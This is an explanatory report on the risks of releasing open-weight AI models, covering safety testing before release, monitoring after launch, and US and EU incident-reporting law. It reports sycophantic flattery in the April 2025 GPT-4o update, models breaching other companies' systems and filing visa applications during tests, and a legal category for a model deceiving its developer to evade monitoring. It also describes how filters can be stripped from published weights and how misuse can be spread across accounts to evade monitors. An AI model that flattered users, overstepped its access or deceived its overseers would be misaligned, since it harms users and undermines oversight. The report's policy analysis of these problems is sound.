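Staged rollouts and rollbacks work only while the developer controls access to the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. OpenAI could roll back its flawed update of GPT-4o, but it couldn't have recalled gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, which people now download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

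Copies of a popular model spread within days. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August 2026, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. By 2 September, users had downloaded the original 94,403 times and one set of compressed copies 74,544 times. Some were probably repeat downloads, but Z.ai had no way to delete any of the copies.

A developer can still publish a corrected version. This works well for a fault such as a broken chat template, because most hosts and users want the correction, but people who want to misuse a dangerous ability will keep the old copy.

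Published weights also lack many of the model's safeguards. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 with systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of the training are in the weights, so another host has to supply its own screening and monitoring. Anyone who has the weights can also alter them to make the model refuse less often.

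Developers may get more durable protection by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which this greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, though one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers have to filter the data before or during training, so they can't leave it until the last week before a release.

### What hosts add on the first day

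Day-zero support lets anyone with an account at a host use a new open-weight model on the day it is released. Without it, the first users would mostly be engineers who could write their own port and had enough machines to hold the model.

Price is not much of a barrier. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one attempt at a simulated attack on a company network, using 100 million tokens, cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

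Ordinary customers could already use Kimi K3 through Moonshot's own service. The release of the weights let them choose between operators with different safeguards. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 on Moonshot's service with a filter active, and on another company's service that ran the official weights with no filter in front of them. Agarwal also turned off the model's reasoning on the second service, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the filter. The audit still shows that customers could use K3 without Moonshot's filter within two weeks of the weights' release, since it was published on 10 August.

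Someone who wants to misuse a model can look for the least careful host. If each of the seven providers that offered K3 through OpenRouter on the first day had a 90% chance of running an adequate filter, independently of the others, the chance that at least one didn't would be

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%

Account checks have the same weakness. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. A host could do this for an open-weight model too, but a customer it turned away could try another host. Filters and account checks are still useful against people who can't run the model themselves, and those are the people who gain access through day-zero support.

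Hosts also set usage rules, some of which have little to do with safety. Databricks, for example, forbids customers from using Kimi models to build competing AI systems and from removing attribution notices.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's CAISI ran the model on its own servers and did not examine differences between hosts. It warned that tests of hosted services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

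#### Requiring safeguards through the licence

A developer could use its licence to set a minimum standard for hosts. The public licence for Moonshot AI's K3 requires users to obey the law but doesn't require filters, monitoring or account checks. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, points out that almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds the licence's $20 million revenue threshold and so needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot could add such requirements to those agreements.

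Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 has a stronger requirement that applies to far fewer companies. As noze explains, a company that sells access to the model must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use, but only if it and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion over twelve months, a threshold 500 times Moonshot's. A licence combining Moonshot's threshold with a review like Z.ai's would cover most large commercial hosts, though it wouldn't stop someone who ran a private copy and ignored the terms.

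### What public weights make possible

The strongest practical argument for open weights is local control. AISI notes that an organisation can adapt an open-weight model to its own work and run it without sending data back to the developer. The developer also can't change or withdraw the model later. This permanence makes a dangerous release hard to correct, but it would benefit a hospital that has spent a year testing a system built on one checkpoint.

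Public weights also help safety researchers, who often need to examine a model's internals. AISI's Model Transparency team relies on them for some of its work, and Casper and colleagues cite independent safety studies that the release of DeepSeek-R1 made possible. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a broader argument that public weights let more people audit a model and find its weaknesses together.

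Defenders can benefit directly from released weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models after guardrails on leading US models blocked its requests. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

Outside testers also don't need the developer's permission to examine public weights or publish what they find, whereas METR needed OpenAI's approval for its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. This independence makes it easier to correct a developer's claims. DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro about level with US models released two months earlier. When CAISI (2026) ran the model on tests it had chosen in advance, some of them private, V4-Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

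### When outside results appear

This kind of scrutiny usually begins after the weights have been released and can no longer be withdrawn. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 after their release, in Kimi K2 Thinking's case within the same month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was an exception.

| Model | Weights released | Government evaluation | Main finding |
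|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | CAISI, tested in November | Most capable Chinese model at its release |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 April 2026 | CAISI, 1 May, 7 days after | About eight months behind the leading US models |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | CAISI, dated 8 July, 22 days after | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but none of ten tasks that involved developing exploits |
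| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI, 23 July, 4 days before | Well below the best models at cyberattacks, but its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting them |

The wait for GLM-5.2 was probably longer than the table shows. CAISI's document includes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so the published version must have appeared at least a month after the weights were released.

A quick evaluation may also skip testing a model's safeguards. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro covered the model's abilities and cost, which helps show how much harm it could do but not how readily it would refuse harmful requests. The GLM-5.2 evaluation took longer and covered much more, including how often the model answered sensitive biology questions. It did so less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

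CAISI isn't neutral either. When NIST, its parent agency, announced an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, the US Secretary of Commerce said the evaluation made clear that "American AI dominates". Britain took part in the K3 evaluation, so national bias is less of a concern there. Private testers can provide another check. The security company Irregular ran its own copy of K3 through three sets of tests for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and found the model particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack.

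#### What developers publish themselves

Developers could fill the gap by publishing their own safety results, but some publish very few. CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no safeguard results for GLM-5.2. Moonshot AI's model page for K3 lists dozens of benchmark scores but no safety tests. The page mentions refusals only to explain how they may have affected rival models' scores.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested what the models could do after being deliberately altered for harmful purposes. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test. Without this test, a developer knows only how the model behaves when users leave its safeguards in place.

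### Testing between the announcement and the release

The eleven-day gap that vLLM had proposed for engineering reasons also gave UK AISI and CAISI a short time to test K3 before the public could download it.

In a week, testers found that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In 41 tests of exploiting flaws in browser software, K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome. The best models did so in 20 tests on average.

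These results were somewhat reassuring about the release, but preliminary. Because of how K3 was hosted, the testers ran only some of their cyber tests, and they based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on a single benchmark. They didn't test biological risks. Their assessment also doesn't mention any agreement under which Moonshot would have postponed the release if the results had been worse.

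To make such a gap a proper safety test, a developer would need to provide three things:

- A frozen checkpoint. The developer could publish a hash of the weights on the day of the announcement, so that testers can later confirm that the public received the version they tested.
- Access to the weights. The developer's own service may have filters that other hosts won't run, and testers can't use it to examine altered copies. Moonshot gave K3's weights to Baseten before the release, so early access for a few trusted safety testers should be practical too.
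- Power to delay. The developer has to decide in advance which results would postpone the release and who makes that decision. Otherwise the testers can only warn people about a model that is about to become public.

#### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai has come closest to doing this. On 14 August 2026 it announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work. Selected security partners got access in the meantime. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights.

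There was good reason for caution. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, says the model's cyber abilities grew faster than the company expected. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, the browser tests that the governments used for K3, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. A safety test of GLM-5.2 would therefore have been a poor guide to GLM-5.3. But Z.ai had used the same base model and changed only the later training, so engine teams probably had little porting to do, and the engineering work gave Z.ai little reason to wait.

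The delay still fell short of a full safety gate. Z.ai set its length in advance, and noze reports that the weights came out three days early, though SGLang lists the model under the original date, 28 August. The model page gives detailed attack scores but no results from the two weeks of safety work. Nothing in the launch accounts suggests that the security partners could have postponed the release. So neither Z.ai nor Moonshot is known to have given outside testers all three things they would need.

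#### How long to wait, and who could insist

If Moonshot had allowed the 20 working days that are appropriate for most tests under the EU code, K3's weights would have come out around 13 August instead of 27 July. Moonshot could have kept selling access in the meantime, so the delay would mostly have affected other hosts, researchers and organisations that wanted to run K3 themselves. That delay seems reasonable for a model with K3's scale and new design, because the test results could still have changed the decision to release the weights.

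AISI estimates that the leading open-weight models match the cyber abilities of the best closed models after four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Defenders with access to the closed models can use those months to find and repair flaws, so delaying an open-weight release by an extra two or three weeks would give them only a little more time. The main purpose of a delay would be to discover an unexpected danger while the developer can still keep the weights private.

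Governments may not require such a delay. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported in August that American companies' open-weight models were exempt from a new federal safety review, which was voluntary in any case. Hosts could impose the delay themselves by refusing to offer a model until outside testers had published their results. People with enough machines could still run it on the first day, but most others would have to wait unless a rival host offered it sooner.

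## Monitoring the released model and meeting legal deadlines

An operator can limit the damage from a fault in a released model only after someone notices it. A crashed server triggers an alarm within minutes, but a model that flatters its users can appear successful for days. The law also sets deadlines for publishing safety information and reporting serious incidents, and some of these deadlines allow much more time than a modern launch takes.

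### The first hour, day and month

| What to watch | Main signals | Who usually sees them first | Response | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service faults | Errors, slow or empty answers, crashed servers | The host's engineers | Restart the servers or send traffic elsewhere | Minutes |
| Answer quality | Scores on fixed test questions, failed tool calls, complaints | Users, then the host or developer | Roll back code or settings | Hours to weeks |
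| Misuse | Filter alerts, repeated suspicious requests from one account | The operator's safety staff | Block the request, then suspend the account | Seconds for a filter, days for an investigation |
| Behaviour that tests missed | Complaints, odd actions by agents, staff impressions | Users and the developer's staff | Change the system prompt, then roll back the model | Days to weeks |

In the first hour, engineers should look mainly for service faults, and they need separate figures for each server, chip type and engine version. If one of 64 servers returns nonsense, it affects only 1.6% of all answers, which is easy to miss in an average but obvious on that server's own chart. Engineers also have to count empty answers, because some hosts report them as successful requests.

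Answer quality takes longer to check. An operator can put the same test questions to the live service every hour and compare the score with the one from before launch. By the formula for comparing two hosts, each test needs about 2,400 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 85% to 82%. But that formula assumes a 5% risk of a false alarm, so an hourly test would raise more than one a day, and engineers soon learn to ignore such frequent alarms. Cutting the risk to one in 10,000 would reduce false alarms to about one every 14 months, but each test would then need about 6,800 questions.

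Misuse monitoring has a worse problem with false alarms, because misuse is so rare. Let *p* be the share of requests that are serious attempts at misuse, *s* the share of these that a filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake. The share of alerts that are correct is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a service gets a million requests a day and one in 100,000 is a serious attempt at misuse. A filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will produce about 1,009 alerts a day, of which nine are correct. At three minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take about 50 hours of staff time a day.

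Staff can detect misuse much better by looking at accounts instead of single requests. Somebody who sends 50 harmful requests will set off about 45 alerts, while an ordinary customer who sends 50 requests will set off 0.05 on average. In practice the gap is smaller because false alerts cluster; a security researcher may trigger dozens in an afternoon. A careful attacker can also spread requests over many accounts or several hosts, so that no single operator sees the pattern. These investigations belong in the first weeks rather than the first day, partly because people need time to find and share new jailbreaks.

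Behaviour that the tests missed is the hardest to monitor because nobody has defined a signal for it. To find it, someone has to read complaints and conversations without knowing what to look for.

### How fast exposure grows

Vercel, a web-hosting company with a gateway to many models, published adoption figures for the launch of TypeSafe AI's model Jev in September 2026. Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history* reports that a tenth of the gateway's paying teams had used Jev within 18 hours, and nearly 13% within 24 hours.

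That is five to six new teams an hour for every 1,000 on the gateway. If the pace was steady, a fault that engineers found after two hours would have reached about 11 teams in every 1,000, and one they found after a day would have reached nearly 130.

These are Vercel's own figures, from a post that promotes its service. They count teams rather than requests, so a team that tried Jev once may count as much as one that moved its whole product to it. Jev was also an exception, since every other recent launch stayed below 7% after a full day. Vercel says Jev had over six times as many teams as Claude Fable 5.1, which suggests that Fable 5.1 reached only about 2%.

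For monitoring, Jev's design may matter more than its popularity. A program sends it questions and gets back choices, scores or true-or-false answers that the program can act on directly, rather than text for people to read. Users complain if a chatbot starts giving strange answers, but a model that starts approving slightly too many retries inside somebody's software may go unnoticed.

#### Names that move users automatically

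The teams on Vercel's gateway had to select Jev themselves. If an application uses a general model name instead, its users all move to a new version at once, without choosing to, when the operator points the name at that version.

This increases the risk because the new version reaches everyone as fast as the operator allows, rather than a few more teams each hour. The customer's own checks also no longer apply, because the customer ran them on the previous version and may not know that anything has changed. A company whose product depends on a model's exact behaviour should ask for a fixed version and test the next one before switching. For casual use, the general name is often better because corrections also arrive automatically.

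ChatGPT shows how large the jump can be. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, or at least 71 million on an average day. By April 2025 OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o, all under the same name, and it rolled out the next one in about a day.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

That update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) frankly explains how the update passed review before release.

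Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's test sets, including those for behaviour. In A/B tests, which compare two versions on small groups of real users, people seemed to like the new one. But some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company's safety tests could block a release, but they were mostly about malicious users.

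OpenAI had to choose between good numbers and a vague unease, and it went with the numbers.

The A/B tests could hardly have caught this fault, because they relied partly on the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had added to the training signals for this update, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely without making the fault easier to detect.

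Events then moved quickly:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began the rollout, and it finished on Friday.
- Over the next two days, staff watched early usage and user feedback. By Sunday they were sure that something was wrong.
- Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour.
- On Monday 28 April, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

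Monitoring worked reasonably well here, in that OpenAI recognised a fault within about three days that all its formal tests had missed. Changing the system prompt first was also sensible, since the change took effect long before the rollback was complete. But by then the faulty version had been available to all ChatGPT users for a weekend, and some were using it for deeply personal advice.

Afterwards OpenAI said that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch even if the A/B results were good. It added tests for sycophancy, promised to give hands-on testers more weight and planned an optional "alpha" phase in some cases, in which volunteers would give direct feedback. It also promised to announce small updates, because it had treated this one as too subtle to mention. Letting testers' judgement block a launch is probably the most valuable of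 these changes, since it addresses the decision that went wrong, but it is also the easiest for a company in a hurry to ignore.

### Incidents in 2026

The GPT-4o update is still one of the best-documented cases of a developer withdrawing a version because of problems it saw after release. In a smaller correction in 2026, vLLM released a newer image for Kimi K3 on AMD chips that fixed the serving software without changing the model.

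The incidents that drew the most official attention in 2026 happened during testing. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Meta had become the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety tests. In October, the US State Department said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the model as a testing model.

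A team that switched on its monitoring only on launch day would have missed all of these cases.

### How well monitoring works

Developers disclose much less about the quality of their monitoring than about the quality of their models. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update gives dates but not the number of affected conversations or complaints. Anthropic's account of its 2025 serving faults gives the shares of traffic affected for only one of the three faults. Neither account gives a detection rate, the share of real faults or misuse that monitoring finds.

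A developer could estimate its monitoring team's miss rate by having staff send, say, 100 harmful requests from accounts the team can't recognise, then counting how many the team finds. If it finds all 100, the true miss rate is probably below 3%. This estimate would apply only to the kinds of misuse that staff thought to plant, so it would be of little use for judging how well the team detects problems like sycophancy in 2025. It would still be far more informative than a statement that the company monitors for misuse.

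Three limits apply even to a good monitoring team:

- Privacy. Engineers may not be free to read the conversations that would explain a fault, as Anthropic found in 2025. Automatic checks can report how often something happens without showing anyone the text, but only for problems that somebody has already thought to count.
- Private and encrypted deployments. Some customers run a model in their own data centre, or under a contract that forbids the operator to store their text. A filter can still check each request as it arrives. But when staff learn of a new jailbreak in week three, they can't search the first two weeks for earlier uses of it.
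- Models on other companies' servers. If a cloud company runs a closed model, it may see the traffic while the developer sees only summaries. With open weights the developer sees nothing unless a host or user reports it.

The more hosts serve an open-weight model on its first day, the less of the traffic each one sees, and each may dismiss as noise a pattern that would be clear in the combined data. Hosts could share counts of suspicious requests and unusual failures without sharing customers' text, and a developer could require this for early access.

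### What the law requires on release day

The main American rules come from two states. The table shows them alongside the EU's code of practice and the White House accord, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Due at release | Due after a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Public report, no later than the release | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
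| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Public report, no later than the release | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, as a way to comply with the AI Act | Safety report to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Nothing | No fixed deadline |

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. In January, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) found that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to meet the compute threshold, and only OpenAI was known to meet both. More developers probably qualify now, as models have grown.

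The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

This duty is easy to meet on release day, because a company can publish the report at the same time as the model and the law sets no minimum time for testing. But that leaves no time for anyone else to use the report. A host that starts selling the model that morning can't first read dozens of pages on its risks and act on them. If California wanted hosts and customers to use these reports, it could require publication a few days earlier. That would be worth the small burden for open weights, because a host's decision can't wait for a later correction from the developer.

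Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. It is unclear from the text whether giving a host early access to the weights, so that it can prepare its servers, counts as development. If it isn't development, the public report is due weeks before the launch. Most developers will presumably treat porting and testing as development.

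The duty leaves a bigger gap for small updates. It also covers a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, but each large developer describes in its own safety framework how it decides what is substantial. OpenAI considered the GPT-4o update too subtle to announce, and a company that took the same view of a similar update today might publish nothing.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this, with the same threshold, the same release-day report and nearly the same definitions. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. A large developer that fails to publish a required document or report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For the smallest company in this category, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue,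 so the company will probably worry more about the damage to its reputation.

Both laws put these duties on the company that trained the model. Neither law requires a host that offers another company's model to produce a transparency report or report incidents by a deadline, even though the host may be the only company that can see how people use the model.

Companies that sign the EU's code promise a fuller report than either state asks for, and they send it to a regulator, the AI Office, instead of publishing it. The report is due by the time they put the model on the market, but they can take up to 15 more business days if they first submit an interim version. This makes a same-day launch easier, but the AI Office may get the full analysis three weeks after customers get the model.

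### Incident deadlines

California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. The limit in New York is 72 hours, starting when the developer determines that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, points out that the New York law adds another state standard while the Trump administration is trying to replace such standards with federal law. In practice, a company that operates in both states will have to meet the shorter limit.

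If these laws had existed and had covered the GPT-4o update, only the 24-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to inform a government while the fault was still live. OpenAI was sure of the problem on Sunday 27 April 2025. A 24-hour report would have been due on Monday, as the rollback began. A 72-hour report would have been due on Wednesday, the day after the rollback ended, and a report under California's 15-day deadline would have been due by 12 May.

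A fifteen-day limit is therefore too long to help contain a fault in a model that reaches everyone in a day. It is easier to defend as a way to collect evidence for later policy, which *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, describes as the law's purpose. New York's limit serves both aims better. It needn't lead to careless reports, because both states let a developer amend its first report as it learns more.

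The narrow definition of an incident matters more than the number of days. Both laws cover four cases:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The laws define such a risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
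- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The GPT-4o update and Anthropic's serving faults almost certainly would not have qualified. The visa applications and the break-ins during testing probably wouldn't have either, unless they involved deception of the fourth kind. Most of what a monitoring team finds in a model's first month will never be reported to either state under these rules. The Carnegie report argues that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

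A broader definition would be hard to write. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the problem with a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, nobody had settled which incidents were serious enough to report. One alternative would be to require developers to file a brief report whenever they withdraw or restrict a released model for safety reasons. Each withdrawal or restriction would have a specific date, so a company couldn't easily dispute that it had happened.

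Any deadline that starts with discovery also creates a perverse incentive, because a developer that monitors badly discovers fewer incidents. A developer that releases open weights may have no way to discover an incident at all. New York's "reasonable belief" wording helps a little because a company can't wait for certainty, but the company still has to know some facts first. SB 53 partly compensates by letting members of the public report incidents too, so a host or an outside researcher could start the process.

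Both states exempt individual reports from their public-records laws, so the public will learn little from them. California must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028.

The EU's rules cover less severe harms than California's. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice sets deadlines that run from when a developer learns its model was involved: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health, to fundamental rights, or to property or the environment. Serious harm to mental health counts, so a sycophantic model could in principle lead to a report in Europe when it wouldn't in California. Shorter deadlines for faster-moving harms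 also suit same-day deployment better than a single deadline, though the EU's 15-day limit has the same weakness as California's.

### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, with commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The terms for the companies amount to "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

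The accord had no deadlines at first, but Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted several in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

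The deadline only requires companies to hire auditors. As Stan notes, there is no date by which the auditors must finish their work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, release a new model the next morning before the auditor had seen any of it, and still keep its promise. The auditors could become useful for later launches, especially if they can see monitoring records as well as test results. The companies would first have to agree on what an auditor may examine and whether a release has to wait for the findings. The assessors who began working inside OpenAI this autumn have published some of their terms, which would be a reasonable starting point.

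According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the planned controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This aim fits the incidents of 2026, but it wouldn't cover a model that gives harmful advice. Microsoft and Amazon aren't among the six companies, although both sell other developers' models on their clouds from release day.

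A separate effort could produce faster reporting. In October, the federal task force behind the accord warned companies against "delayed notification" of incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the task force's vice chairs, Emil Michael, will build a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. This range of problems is much broader than the definition in the state laws, and other hosts of a newly released model would want to hear about a jailbreak that works on it the same day. But the task force discussed no new rules at its first formal meeting, so companies would still decide what to report and when.

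Congress could instead require a test before release. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed federal framework that would make an evaluation by CAISI mandatory. Under the proposal, CAISI couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allowed. If developers can put a model into service everywhere on the day they finish it, an evaluator with too few staff will often miss its deadline.
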